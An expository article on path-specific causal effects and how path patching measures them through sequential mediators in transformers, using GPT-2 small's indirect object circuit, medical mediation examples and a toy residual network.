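# Path-specific effects and path patching through sequential mediators in transformers

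## A transformer as a causal graph with ordered mediators

A path-specific effect is the part of a cause's influence on an outcome that travels along chosen routes. Statisticians and epidemiologists developed the idea for questions such as how much of a drug's benefit comes through lower blood pressure and how much comes through other routes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain what a neural network computes by examining its parts, ask the same kind of question about language models. The cause is the prompt, the outcome is the model's prediction, and the routes run through the model's internal parts. Path patching measures these effects by feeding one prompt to some routes and a different prompt to the rest.

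Most current language models are transformers. A neural network's code specifies its causal graph, whereas researchers in most sciences have to guess the graph and argue over which arrows belong in it. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a model's computation graph as the full causal graph from input to output. A mediator in this graph is a part of the model that passes on the input's influence. In a transformer, earlier mediators feed later ones, so the routes overlap, and it becomes complicated to work out how much influence runs through one part.

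### The forward pass

Much of the work on path patching uses GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. Each layer contains 12 attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP). The heads and MLPs are the model's components.

The model first turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, the embedding, which also encodes the token's position. These vectors start the residual stream, a running sum with one vector per token position. Each component reads from the stream and adds its result back. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position it forms a query, compares it with keys from that position and all earlier ones, and takes a weighted average of the corresponding values. An MLP works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one score for each possible next token.

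Write $r_i$ for the stream after layer $i$, $m_i$ for its state halfway through the layer, and $h_{i,k}$ for head $k$ of layer $i$. Then

$$m_i = r_{i-1} + \sum_{k=1}^{12} h_{i,k}(r_{i-1}), \qquad r_i = m_i + \mathrm{MLP}_i(m_i).$$

These two equations determine the order of the mediators. All the heads in a layer read the same state, $r_{i-1}$, which does not yet contain their outputs, so they cannot affect each other. The layer's MLP reads $m_i$, which contains those outputs, so every head can affect the MLP in its layer. (Some other transformers compute a layer's heads and MLP in parallel, so their graphs have no arrow from a head to the MLP in its layer.) No component can affect an earlier one, so the graph is directed and acyclic.

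Because components add their outputs to the stream, what a head in layer 3 writes is still there when layer 9 reads it, unless a component in between has written an opposing vector. The head can therefore affect the logits directly, through one later component, or through a chain of them. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) gives an example, with layers numbered from 0 to 11. MLP 10 contributes to the logits directly and also changes what the heads and MLP of layer 11 read. An experimenter can alter the direct contribution without changing layer 11's inputs.

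### Choosing the graph

The code fixes the computation, but it doesn't fix a unique graph. One option is to make the states of the residual stream nodes in their own right. A head then has a single outgoing arrow, into the next state of the stream, and everything downstream reads from there. The other option is to eliminate those states. The stream is a sum, so anyone can expand it:

$$r_\ell = r_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{\ell}\Big(\mathrm{MLP}_i + \sum_{k} h_{i,k}\Big).$$

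Each component now takes the output of every earlier component as a separate input, with one arrow for each pair. Interpretability researchers call this the residual rewrite. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) measures single components on a graph that allows stream states as nodes, but uses the rewritten graph to find circuits, which are small subgraphs that carry out a behaviour.

Both graphs give the same model outputs, but they allow different interventions. If the stream states are nodes, changing the arrow out of a head changes what all later components that read its output receive. In the rewritten graph, an experimenter can change only what one of those components receives from the head.

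*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) unrolls a two-layer transformer into a graph whose six nodes are the embedding, two attention blocks, two MLPs and the final readout. Connecting each node to every later one takes 15 edges. The paper then separates the query, key and value inputs of the attention blocks, which raises the number to 23.

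Separating a head's query, key and value inputs matters because queries and keys determine where the head attends, and values determine what it copies from there. An earlier component can change where a head attends without changing its value input, and a graph with only one edge per pair of components cannot represent this difference. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small when the three inputs are separate. The same graph has 11,611 edges when each head has a single input.

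Layer normalisation complicates the treatment of an edge as a simple additive message. GPT-2's components read the stream after normalisation, which rescales the whole vector by its own size, so the effective strength of one message depends on all the others. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* that the usual remedy is to count the normalisation as part of the component doing the reading. The graph stays exact under this convention, but each edge can be described as a fixed linear map from the writer's output to the reader's input only in models without normalisation.

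The graph can also be finer or coarser. In a finer graph, each token position can have its own copy of every component, or single neurons can be nodes, although Tan and colleagues point out that a neuron-level graph can exceed billions of edges even for a fairly small language model. In a coarser graph, a whole attention layer can be one node. Any claim about "the path from A to B" is relative to a particular graph, which papers don't always specify.

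### The indirect object task

The standard test case is indirect object identification, from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). In this task, GPT-2 small should complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A simple procedure for the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one left over.

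The outcome measure is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two names' probabilities, so it doesn't change when a component raises or lowers both logits equally, for example by making names in general more likely. Over 100,000 examples, Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and the model gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

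A causal effect needs a contrast, so the experimenter pairs each original sentence, the clean input $x$, with a corrupted input $x'$. In this work, the corrupted input usually keeps the sentence frame but has three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Susan gave a drink to", so the recipe has no repeated name to discard. The experimenter still measures how strongly the output favors Mary over John.

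The choice of partner determines what the experiment measures. If the partner instead swapped the two names' roles, it would still contain a repeated name, and the parts of the model that detect repetition would contribute less to the contrast. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) found this in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. Wang's circuit has 26 heads, including four induction heads that help to register that a name has occurred before. When heads are ranked by the effect of corrupting them one at a time, all four induction heads fall outside the top 26 under a symmetric swap of names, but one of them ranks second when the partner has three unrelated names.

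In the circuit that Wang and colleagues describe, duplicate token heads (head 1 of layer 0 and head 0 of layer 3, written 0.1 and 3.0) detect that "John" has occurred before. S-inhibition heads such as 8.6 move this information to the end of the sentence, where it shifts the queries of the name mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) away from John. The name movers then copy "Mary" into the output. These heads are sequential mediators, and a score for any single head would not show that they form a chain.

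### Effects through one mediator

It helps to begin with one component, $M$, and treat the rest of the model as background. Let $Y$ be the logit difference. $Y(x)$ is its value on the clean input and $Y(x')$ its value on the corrupted one. The total effect of changing the input from corrupted to clean is

$$TE = Y(x) - Y(x').$$

To divide this between $M$ and everything else, we need a run in which $M$ and the rest of the model receive different inputs. The nested notation $Y(x, M(x'))$ denotes the outcome when the model runs on $x$ but $M$ outputs what it would have output on $x'$. When $x' = x$, this is an ordinary run, so $Y(x, M(x)) = Y(x)$.

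Pearl (2001) used this device to define direct and indirect effects for models of any shape. Older methods held the mediator at a constant and read effects off the coefficients of a linear equation. Pearl instead lets the mediator take the value it would naturally have had under one of the two inputs, hence the names "natural direct effect" and "natural indirect effect". Taking the corrupted input as the starting point, they are

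$$NDE = Y(x, M(x')) - Y(x'), \qquad NIE = Y(x', M(x)) - Y(x').$$

To measure the direct effect, we switch everything except $M$ to the clean input, and to measure the indirect effect, we switch only $M$. "Direct" means only "not through $M$", so with one head of GPT-2 small as the mediator, the direct effect still runs through the other 155 components. Every component has such a bypass, as Vaidvanathan and colleagues stress, because the residual stream carries information past it. If the component is a head, the other heads in its layer also carry information past it.

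Each definition has a counterpart that uses the other input as its background. The two versions of the indirect effect are called "pure" and "total", as are the two versions of the direct effect.

| Effect | Difference | What switches from corrupted to clean |
|---|---|---|
| Pure indirect | $Y(x', M(x)) - Y(x')$ | $M$, with the rest corrupted |
| Total indirect | $Y(x) - Y(x, M(x'))$ | $M$, with the rest clean |
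| Pure direct | $Y(x, M(x')) - Y(x')$ | The rest, with $M$ corrupted |
| Total direct | $Y(x) - Y(x', M(x))$ | The rest, with $M$ clean |

The total effect splits into the total indirect and pure direct effects if we add and subtract $Y(x, M(x'))$, and into the pure indirect and total direct effects if we add and subtract $Y(x', M(x))$. The two pure effects do not generally sum to the total. For example, suppose that $Y(x) = 3$, $Y(x') = 0$, $Y(x, M(x')) = 1$ and $Y(x', M(x)) = 0.5$. The total indirect effect is 2 and the pure direct effect is 1, while the pure indirect effect is 0.5 and the total direct effect is 2.5, so both pairs sum to 3. The two pure effects sum to only 1.5, and the remaining 1.5 is an interaction between $M$ and the paths that bypass it.

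### Noising and denoising

Activation patching gives a component $M$ the output it would have on one input while the model runs on another. This takes a few lines of code in a network, but the medical equivalent is impossible because nobody can give a patient a drug while keeping the patient's blood pressure as it would be without the drug. The experimenter runs the model on the first input and stores $M$'s output, then runs it on the second input and replaces $M$'s output with the stored vector. The replacement doesn't affect earlier components or the other heads in the same layer, and every later component computes its output from the altered residual stream.

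Noising puts the corrupted value into a clean run and measures how far the logit difference falls. This drop, $Y(x) - Y(x, M(x'))$, is the total indirect effect. Denoising puts the clean value into a corrupted run and measures how far the logit difference rises. This rise, $Y(x', M(x)) - Y(x')$, is the pure indirect effect. Roughly, noising tests whether the model needs the component's clean output, and denoising tests whether that output alone restores the behaviour. Both effects combine every path from $M$ to the logits, whether direct or through later components. Wang and colleagues devised path patching to measure these paths separately.

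Researchers also use zeros, averages over many prompts, or random noise as replacement values instead of activations from a second prompt. Mueller and colleagues warn that this choice affects which components are identified as important. An average activation is generally not $M(x')$ for any input $x'$, so inserting one does not, strictly speaking, measure a natural effect.

The term "natural indirect effect" (NIE) has two meanings. Pearl uses it for the pure indirect effect, while others, following Robins and Greenland (1992), use it for the total indirect effect. Vaidvanathan and colleagues adopt the second usage, so in their paper noising measures the NIE. *CausalPrune* (2026), on removing unneeded tokens from vision-language models, uses the term for the pure version, then adds this to the pure direct effect and equates the sum with the total effect. That equality holds only when the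 contributions of $M$ and its bypass are additive, which the paper's independence assumption does not guarantee.

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) also calls the noising effect the natural indirect effect (NIE). This is consistent with Pearl because the paper describes the change as running from the clean input to the corrupted one. Noising then switches $M$ alone and leaves the rest of the model at the starting input, which is what "pure" means. If the clean input is the treatment instead, as in the table above, the same experiment gives a "total" effect with the opposite sign, and denoising gives the "pure" one. The safest way to interpret a reported NIE is to check which input the rest of the model was running on.

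### How many paths there are

A path is a directed route from the input to the logits through particular components. Counting them in GPT-2 small is easy if one ignores token positions. At a layer's attention stage a path can pass through one of 12 heads or skip them all by staying in the residual stream, which gives 13 choices. It can then pass through the MLP or skip it, which gives 2. Each layer therefore offers 13 × 2 = 26 choices, and 12 layers offer

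$$26^{12} \approx 9.5 \times 10^{16}$$

paths. The residual rewrite leaves this number alone, since skipping a stretch of the stream in one graph corresponds to a direct edge in the other. At a million patched runs per second, trying each path once would take about 3,000 years.

The graph has far fewer edges than paths, because the number of edges grows only with the square of the depth, while each added layer multiplies the number of paths by 26. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also note that the number of paths in residual networks in general is exponential in depth.

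Finer graphs have even more paths. If a path can enter each head as a query, a key or a value, the attention stage offers 37 choices instead of 13, and the total rises to $74^{12}$, about $2.7 \times 10^{22}$. Separating token positions raises it further. For example, the route from the embedding through heads 3.0, 8.6 and 9.9 to the logits is a single path in the coarser graph. The example sentence has 14 tokens, and information can only move forwards or stay where it is. The route can start at any token and change position at each of the three heads, but it must end at the last token, so it has 560 versions. In Wang's account of the circuit, the relevant versions pass through the second "John", enter 8.6 as a value, and enter 9.9 as a query.

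Coarser graphs have fewer paths. If each attention layer is a single node, there are four choices per layer and about 17 million paths, few enough to enumerate. But the three heads on this route can then no longer be distinguished from the other heads in their layers.

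## Defining the effect along a single path

Activation patching can't isolate a route such as the one from the embedding through heads 3.0, 8.6 and 9.9, because replacing a head's output changes the input to every later component. Holding components constant doesn't isolate the route either, because the heads on it have to vary, and they then pass the change along all their other outgoing edges. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) solves this by intervening on edges instead of nodes, so that a variable can change while some of the variables that depend on it still receive its old value.

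### A drug with side effects

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, illustrate the idea with AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS patients. In their simplified model, AZT can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Pneumonia leads to treatment with antibiotics, and headaches lead patients to take painkillers. Every variable except headache affects survival directly, so there are four paths from the drug to survival:

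- AZT → survival
- AZT → pneumonia → survival
- AZT → pneumonia → antibiotics → survival
- AZT → headaches → painkillers → survival

Here the natural direct effect is the effect of taking AZT while pneumonia and headaches stay as they would have been without it. The natural indirect effect is the effect of those two complications on a patient who doesn't take the drug.

Neither effect helps with the question of whether AZT and antibiotics interact badly. For that, Avin and colleagues compare the total effect of AZT with its effect when they block only the arrow from antibiotics to survival. Blocking the arrow doesn't mean withholding antibiotics. The arrow still carries a dose, namely the dose this patient would have taken without AZT. If 1 stands for AZT and 0 for no AZT, and $P$, $B$, $H$ and $K$ stand for pneumonia, antibiotics, headaches and painkillers, survival in this imagined case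 is

$$S\big(1,\; P(1),\; B(P(0)),\; K(H(1))\big).$$

Pneumonia appears twice in the expression, with two different values. Survival depends on the pneumonia the patient would have on AZT, while the antibiotics depend on the pneumonia the same patient would have off AZT. The expression still has a definite value for each patient.

### The effect subgraph

The general definition begins with a choice of edges, the effect subgraph $g$, which contains the paths of interest. Let $x'$ be the reference input (the corrupted prompt, say) and $x$ the input we switch to. There are three steps:

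1. Run the original model on $x'$ and record the value of every variable.
2. Build a modified model in which each edge outside $g$ always delivers the value recorded for its source. Edges inside $g$ work as usual.
3. Take the total effect of switching from $x'$ to $x$ in the modified model.

In symbols, let variable $V_i$ have the function $f_i$. Split its parents into those linked to it by an edge in $g$, with values $pa_i(g)$, and the rest, with values $pa_i(\bar g)$. The modified model replaces $f_i$ with

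$$f_i^{\,g}\big(pa_i(g)\big) = f_i\big(pa_i(g),\, pa_i(\bar g)'\big),$$

where the prime marks the values recorded under $x'$. On the reference input, the modified model does exactly what the original does, since the frozen inputs already have the values they would have had anyway. The effect along $g$ is therefore

$$SE_g = Y_g(x) - Y(x').$$

The original definition also has a term $u$ for everything else that distinguishes one individual from another, and researchers usually average over it. A transformer's logits depend only on the prompt, so researchers can compute the effect exactly for each pair of prompts and average over pairs.

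Different subgraphs can define the same effect. In the AZT graph, headaches influence survival only through painkillers, so it makes no difference whether we block the arrow into headaches, the arrow from headaches to painkillers, or the arrow from painkillers to survival. Similarly, we can block the arrow from pneumonia to antibiotics instead of the one from antibiotics to survival. But we can't block the arrow from AZT to pneumonia instead, because that would also remove pneumonia's own effect on survival. Avin and colleagues give the general rule that blocking every edge out of a variable has the same result as blocking every edge into it. Noising a component is an example, since it is equivalent to leaving all the component's outgoing edges out of $g$ and including every other edge in the model.

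### Two ordered mediators

With two mediators, where $M_1$ can affect $M_2$ but not the reverse, a single expression covers every possible case. Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2015), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, write it as

$$Y\big(x_1,\; M_1(x_2),\; M_2(x_3,\, M_1(x_4))\big).$$

The input appears in four slots, one for each path. One example is the effect of heavy drinking on blood pressure, where $M_1$ is body mass index (BMI) and $M_2$ is the level of GGT, an enzyme measured in the blood.

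| Slot | Path | In the drinking example |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | $x \to Y$ | Neither BMI nor GGT |
| $x_2$ | $x \to M_1 \to Y$ | BMI only |
| $x_3$ | $x \to M_2 \to Y$ | GGT only |
| $x_4$ | $x \to M_1 \to M_2 \to Y$ | BMI, then GGT |

$M_1$ appears twice because the outcome and $M_2$ both depend on it. The outcome takes the copy evaluated at $x_2$, and $M_2$ takes the copy evaluated at $x_4$. In an ordinary run, all four slots hold the same input, so the two copies are equal.

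*Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (2012) gives a recursive rule for setting the slots from a choice of edges $g$, and notes that the rule is equivalent to Pearl's replacement of equations. The rule starts at the outcome and sets each of its direct causes. If the edge from a cause is not in $g$, that cause takes its reference value. If the edge is in $g$, the cause takes the new input value when it is the input itself, and when it is a mediator, its value is found by applying the same rule to that mediator.

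Take the path $x \to M_1 \to M_2 \to Y$. The outcome reads the input and $M_1$ along excluded edges, so those arguments are $x'$ and $M_1(x')$. It reads $M_2$ along a chosen edge, so we turn to $M_2$, which reads the input along an excluded edge and $M_1$ along a chosen one. The result is

$$Y\big(x',\; M_1(x'),\; M_2(x',\, M_1(x))\big),$$

with only the fourth slot switched. Subtracting $Y(x')$ gives the effect along the path.

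This is the effect when the other three slots hold the reference input. Each of those slots can hold either input, so each of the four paths has eight possible background settings, for a total of 32 single-path effects. Daniel and colleagues list all 32 and say that earlier work had defined only the four in which every other path stays at the reference.

### A toy residual network

The choice of background can matter a great deal, as a very small network shows. It has one number as its input and two components that write to a running sum:

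$$m_1 = x, \qquad m_2 = \max(0,\; x + m_1 - 1), \qquad y = (x + m_1 + m_2)^2.$$

Component $m_1$ copies the input. Component $m_2$ reads the sum so far, subtracts 1 and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. The readout squares the final sum. When $x = 0$, both components and the network output 0. When $x = 1$, both components output 1 and $y = 3^2 = 9$, so the total effect is 9.

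Now give each path its own copy of the input:

$$y = \big(x_1 + x_2 + \max(0,\; x_3 + x_4 - 1)\big)^2.$$

As long as every slot holds 0 or 1, $m_2$ outputs 1 only if $x_3$ and $x_4$ are both 1.

We start from the all-0 background and switch on one path at a time. The direct path alone gives $1^2 = 1$, and so does the path through $m_1$ alone. The path through $m_2$ alone gives 0 because $m_2$ requires both of its inputs to be on. The path through $m_1$ and then $m_2$ gives 0 for the same reason, so the four effects sum to 2.

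Next, we start from the all-1 background and switch off one path at a time. Switching off the direct path lowers the sum before squaring from 3 to 2, so the output falls from 9 to 4, a loss of 5. Switching off the path through only $m_1$ has the same result. Switching off either path into $m_2$ sets $m_2$ to 0, which also lowers the output by 5. The four effects now sum to 20.

| Path | From all 0 | From all 1 | Values over all eight backgrounds |
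|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 5 | 1 (three times), 3 (four times), 5 (once) |
| $m_1$ only | 1 | 5 | 1 (three times), 3 (four times), 5 (once) |
| $m_2$ only | 0 | 5 | 0 (four times), 1 (once), 3 (twice), 5 (once) |
| $m_1$, then $m_2$ | 0 | 5 | 0 (four times), 1 (once), 3 (twice), 5 (once) |
| Sum | 2 | 20 | |

Neither sum is 9. The all-0 effects leave out everything that happens only when several paths are on together, and the all-1 effects count some of it more than once. For example, both paths into $m_2$ get the full credit for its output. So "the effect of the path through $m_1$ and then $m_2$" has no value until someone states the background. It could be 0, 1, 3 or 5. (Some ways of mixing backgrounds do give four effects that sum to 9.)

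Percentages calculated from such effects can mislead. Daniel and colleagues point out that Albert and Nelson (2011) reported each all-0 effect as a proportion of the sum of the all-0 effects, which doesn't generally equal the total effect. In the toy network, this method would assign half of the influence to the direct path, half to the path through $m_1$ only, and none to the two paths through $m_2$. Yet switching off either of those two paths in a normal run removes more than half of the output.

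Weinberger's *Path-Specific Effects* calls the effect measured against the all-0 background "sufficient" and the effect measured against the all-1 background "necessary". Its example is the contraceptive pill, which can cause blood clots through a chemical it produces but also prevents pregnancy, itself a cause of clots. Someone who isn't taking the pill might ask how it would change their risk of clots if their chance of pregnancy stayed the same, which is a question about the sufficient direct effect. Someone who is taking it might ask what their risk would be without the pill if their chance of pregnancy stayed as low as it is now, which is a question about the necessary direct effect.

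### When the background matters

In a linear model, the background does not change a path's effect. If we remove the threshold and the square from the toy network, so that $m_2 = x + m_1$ and $y = x + m_1 + m_2$, each path contributes 1 in every background and the total is 4. More generally, the effect of a path in a linear model is the product of the coefficients along its edges, times the change in the input.

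Some real systems come close to this. Daniel and colleagues estimated all 32 effects for 1,275 men in the Russian city of Izhevsk. Heavy drinking raised systolic blood pressure by an estimated 7.63 mmHg. Across the eight backgrounds, the effect through GGT alone varied only from 2.85 to 3.10 mmHg, and the direct effect from 5.07 to 5.25. The confidence intervals were far wider than these ranges, and the data gave only weak evidence of interactions, so the choice of background hardly affected the conclusions.

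Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured the effect of each head in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, using 1,000 pairs of prompts in which the corrupted prompt had three unrelated names. Denoising name mover head 9.9 raised the logit difference by 2.575, while noising it lowered the difference by 0.294. The denoising effect is nearly nine times as large, although the paths are the same and only the background differs.

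The duplicate token and induction heads show the opposite pattern. They have almost no effect when the rest of the model runs on the corrupted prompt, and a larger effect when it runs on the clean prompt. They resemble the paths through $m_2$ in the toy network, which have no effect unless other paths are on.

Agreement between the methods also depends on how similar the two prompts are. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads in GPT-2 small by each method. The rank correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was 0.15.

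### Natural effects as special cases

In the four-slot expression, a natural indirect effect switches every path through the mediator, and a natural direct effect switches the rest. The paths through $M_1$ are those of slots $x_2$ and $x_4$, so its pure indirect effect is

$$Y\big(x',\; M_1(x),\; M_2(x',\, M_1(x))\big) - Y(x').$$

The two copies of $M_1$ are equal, as they are when an experimenter denoises $M_1$. *Inference for Causal Path-Specific Effects in Longitudinal Studies with Repeated Treatments* (2026) works through the same case, giving the new input to both paths that begin with the edge into the earlier mediator. For $M_2$, we switch slots $x_3$ and $x_4$. If we treat both mediators as a block, the direct effect uses only $x_1$ and the indirect effect uses the other three.

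The toy network gives these values:

| Mediator | Pure indirect | Total indirect | Pure direct | Total direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $m_1$ | 1 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| $m_2$ | 1 | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| Both as a block | 4 | 8 | 1 | 5 |

The pure indirect effect through $m_2$ is 1, although each of the two paths through $m_2$ has an effect of 0 by itself in the same background. The effect of a set of paths therefore need not equal the sum of the individual paths' effects.

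The gap between the total and pure indirect effects through $m_2$ is $5 - 1 = 4$. Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that when the output is a smooth function of the residual stream, this gap equals the change in the component's output, times the change in what bypasses it, times the function's average curvature. Here $m_2$ changes by 1, the bypass $x + m_1$ changes by 2, and the second derivative of the square is 2, so the gap is $1 \times 2 \times 2 = 4$.

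An effect "through $M_2$" can include more than the effect along $x \to M_2 \to Y$, though the two are easy to confuse. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, discuss a study that invited unemployed people to job-search workshops and tracked their depressive symptoms. The workshops might raise participants' confidence in their abilities, which might then help them find work. The natural indirect effect through finding work includes this route. To isolate the part that doesn't depend on a prior gain in confidence, researchers need the effect along a single path, which some of the literature calls a "partial" or "semi-natural" indirect effect.

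### Why not hold things at fixed values?

All these definitions give excluded edges the values they would have had under one of the two inputs. For direct effects, a simpler method also works: holding the mediators at constants, which gives a "controlled" direct effect. In the toy network, fixing both mediators and changing $x$ from 0 to 1 in the readout changes the output by $1 + 2(m_1 + m_2)$. This change is 1 if both mediators are fixed at 0, 5 if they are fixed at 1, and 41 if they are fixed at 10, a value neither mediator takes on either input.

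Controlled and natural direct effects can differ sharply. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin if and only if treated with a drug that works only in combination with aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect is zero, because this patient takes no aspirin without treatment and the drug does nothing without aspirin. Its controlled direct effect with aspirin fixed at an ordinary dose is positive.

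There is no controlled indirect effect, because to isolate one we would have to disable the direct edge from $x$ to $Y$, and that edge has no variable to hold constant. We also can't isolate a path through several mediators, such as $x \to M_1 \to M_2 \to Y$, by holding its mediators constant. Both must vary to transmit the effect, so fixing either one removes the effect we want to measure.

In a neural network, an experimenter can set any edge to any constant, and so can fix the excluded edges and let the path vary. The difficulty is choosing the constants. For the path through $m_1$ and then $m_2$ in the toy network, the excluded edges are the ones from $x$ to the readout, from $m_1$ to the readout, and from $x$ to $m_2$. The effect is 0 if all three are set to 0, 5 if they are set to 1, and 1.25 if they are set to 0.5, the average over the two inputs. This last effect matches none of the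 eight values in the earlier table. Natural values are at least ones the model computes on a real prompt, and choosing between them means choosing which prompt's values each path carries.

### More than two mediators

The same construction works for $n$ ordered mediators when each one can affect all the later ones. A path can include or skip each mediator, so there are $2^n$ paths. Zhou (2020), in *Semiparametric Estimation for Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Causally Ordered Mediators*, labels each slot by the mediators on its path, which makes long expressions easier to read. With three mediators there are eight slots:

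$$Y\Big(x_\varnothing,\; M_1(x_1),\; M_2\big(x_2, M_1(x_{12})\big),\; M_3\big(x_3,\, M_1(x_{13}),\, M_2(x_{23}, M_1(x_{123}))\big)\Big).$$

$M_1$ now appears four times, $M_2$ twice and $M_3$ once. Each extra mediator doubles the number of slots, because the new mediator takes its own copy of every input the outcome already had.

The number of background settings grows much faster than the number of paths. With $n$ mediators, each path has $2^n - 1$ other paths alongside it, and each of these can be on or off, so the path's effect has $2^{2^n - 1}$ versions. This is 2 for one mediator, 8 for two and, as Zhou notes, 128 for three. The coarse graph of GPT-2 small, with one node for each attention layer and each MLP, has $n = 24$ and 17 million paths. The number of versions of each path's effect has about five million digits.

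With three or more mediators, the slots can also describe sets of paths that no effect subgraph can. Suppose we want to switch on only $x \to M_1 \to M_2 \to Y$ and $x \to M_2 \to M_3 \to Y$. A subgraph with all the edges of these two paths also contains $x \to M_2 \to Y$ and $x \to M_1 \to M_2 \to M_3 \to Y$. Leaving those two off requires $M_2$ to send different values to $Y$ and $M_3$, each computed from a different mixture of inputs.

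Statisticians often avoid this growth by allowing each mediator only one input. *Identification, Estimation, and Inference for Sequential Causally Ordered Mediation Pathways* (Kundu, Chen and Song, 2026) defines its general framework so that every copy of $M_1$ uses the same input, every copy of $M_2$ uses the same input, and so on. Zhou makes the same restriction because data on people can't identify the other combinations without stronger assumptions. This restriction leaves $n + 1$ switches instead of $2^n$, so GPT-2 small would have 25 instead of 17 million. But each switch now controls every path that starts with the same edge out of the input. Only the direct path and the path through the last mediator alone can still be switched by themselves. Isolating any other path requires at least one mediator to send its value on one input to some of the nodes that read it and its value on the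 other input to the rest.

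## Path patching step by step

Path patching lets one component send different values to different later components. Wang and colleagues do this with ordinary runs of the model. They compute the input that a later component, the receiver, would get if an earlier component, the sender, alone had changed. They then give the receiver that input in an otherwise clean run.

### Four runs of the model

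Take duplicate token head 3.0, which detects the repeated name, as the sender and the value input of S-inhibition head 8.6 as the receiver. To measure how much the model's preference for "Mary" depends on this link, we need four forward passes (runs from prompt to logits):

1. Run the corrupted prompt and store every head's output.
2. Run the clean prompt, store every head's output and note the logit difference.
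3. Run the clean prompt again, but give 3.0 its output from pass 1 and freeze every other head at its output from pass 2. Let the MLPs and layer normalisations compute from whatever reaches them. Record the values that 8.6 would compute in this run.
4. Run the clean prompt once more, replacing only 8.6's values with the recorded ones. Let everything downstream compute as usual, and note the logit difference.

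The effect is the drop in logit difference from pass 2 to pass 4. Pass 3 only supplies the recorded values, so its logits don't matter. Wang and colleagues average the effect over more than 200 prompt pairs.

In symbols, let $h$ be the sender, $H$ all the other heads, and $v$ the receiver's input. Then

$$\tilde v = v\big(x,\; h(x'),\; H(x)\big), \qquad \text{effect} = Y(x) - Y(x, \tilde v).$$

The same procedure in pseudocode is:

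```
path_patch(clean, corrupted, sender, receivers):
    bad  = run(corrupted)                      # pass 1
    good = run(clean)                          # pass 2

    run(clean) with                            # pass 3
        sender output      = bad[sender]
        other head outputs = good[head]
        MLPs, layer norms  recomputed
    saved = what each receiver input would be in this run

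    final = run(clean) with                    # pass 4
        receiver inputs    = saved
        everything else    recomputed

    return logit_diff(good) - logit_diff(final)
```

A receiver can be the query, key or value input of a head, or the final state of the residual stream. If it is the final state, pass 4 only converts that state into logits, and the result is the sender's direct effect on the output. When Wang and colleagues tested every head this way, patching name movers 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 reduced the logit difference most. Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 increased it, so these two heads normally lower the model's preference for the right answer.

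Freezing the other heads also stops them from compensating for the damage. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three name movers with averages, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. A direct-effect measurement excludes this compensation, since the later heads stay at their clean outputs. Noising a whole head includes it, which probably helps explain why noising 9.9 has such a small effect. When the receiver is in the middle of the model, pass 4 recomputes all the later heads, so the result includes any compensation after the receiver.

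### What a "direct" effect includes

Wang and colleagues define the direct link from sender to receiver as all routes through residual connections and MLPs that avoid other heads. A head in layer $i$ can reach a head in layer $j$ through or around each of the $j - i$ MLPs between them, so there are $2^{\,j-i}$ routes. There are 32 routes from head 3.0 to head 8.6, 8 from head 9.9 to the logits, and 4,096 from a layer 0 head to the logits.

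The bundle contains even more paths when traced from prompt to output, because the sender's replacement output reflects the corrupted prompt along every route into the sender, and pass 4 lets the receiver's change spread along every route out of the receiver. In the graph with one entry per head, the experiment on heads 3.0 and 8.6 switches about 20 billion paths. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) points out that existing path-patching methods act on sets of paths that share certain edges, and that isolating one complete path takes a different method.

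Suppose that a single MLP, $m$, sits between the sender and the receiver, and that the rest of the stream is $s$. When the sender's output changes from $h$ to $h'$, the stream that the receiver reads changes by

$$(h' - h) + \big[m(s + h') - m(s + h)\big].$$

Freezing the MLP would remove the bracket, which can be large and can have either sign. For example, if the MLP writes back −0.7 times whatever the sender adds, recomputing it leaves only 30% of the change.

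*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes two structures that ordinary activation patching can't tell apart. In one, component A affects C only through B. In the other, A affects C directly, while B also reads A and boosts or cancels its signal. Distinguishing these structures is one of the main uses of path patching, but under Wang's convention it works only if B is a head. If B is an MLP, both structures count as a direct effect of A on C.

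The convention suits a task that consists mostly of moving names around, which is what attention heads do. But Wang and colleagues found that the task also depends on MLPs. GPT-2 small still did well when they knocked out any single MLP after the first, but it failed when they knocked out all of those MLPs together.

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* studies how the model completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a year after 32. It treats MLPs as separate nodes, so the direct path from MLP 10 to the logits excludes MLP 11. To measure what layer 10's attention contributes through MLP 10, the experimenters explicitly list two routes and patch them together. One goes straight from MLP 10 to the logits, and the other goes from MLP 10 through MLP 11.

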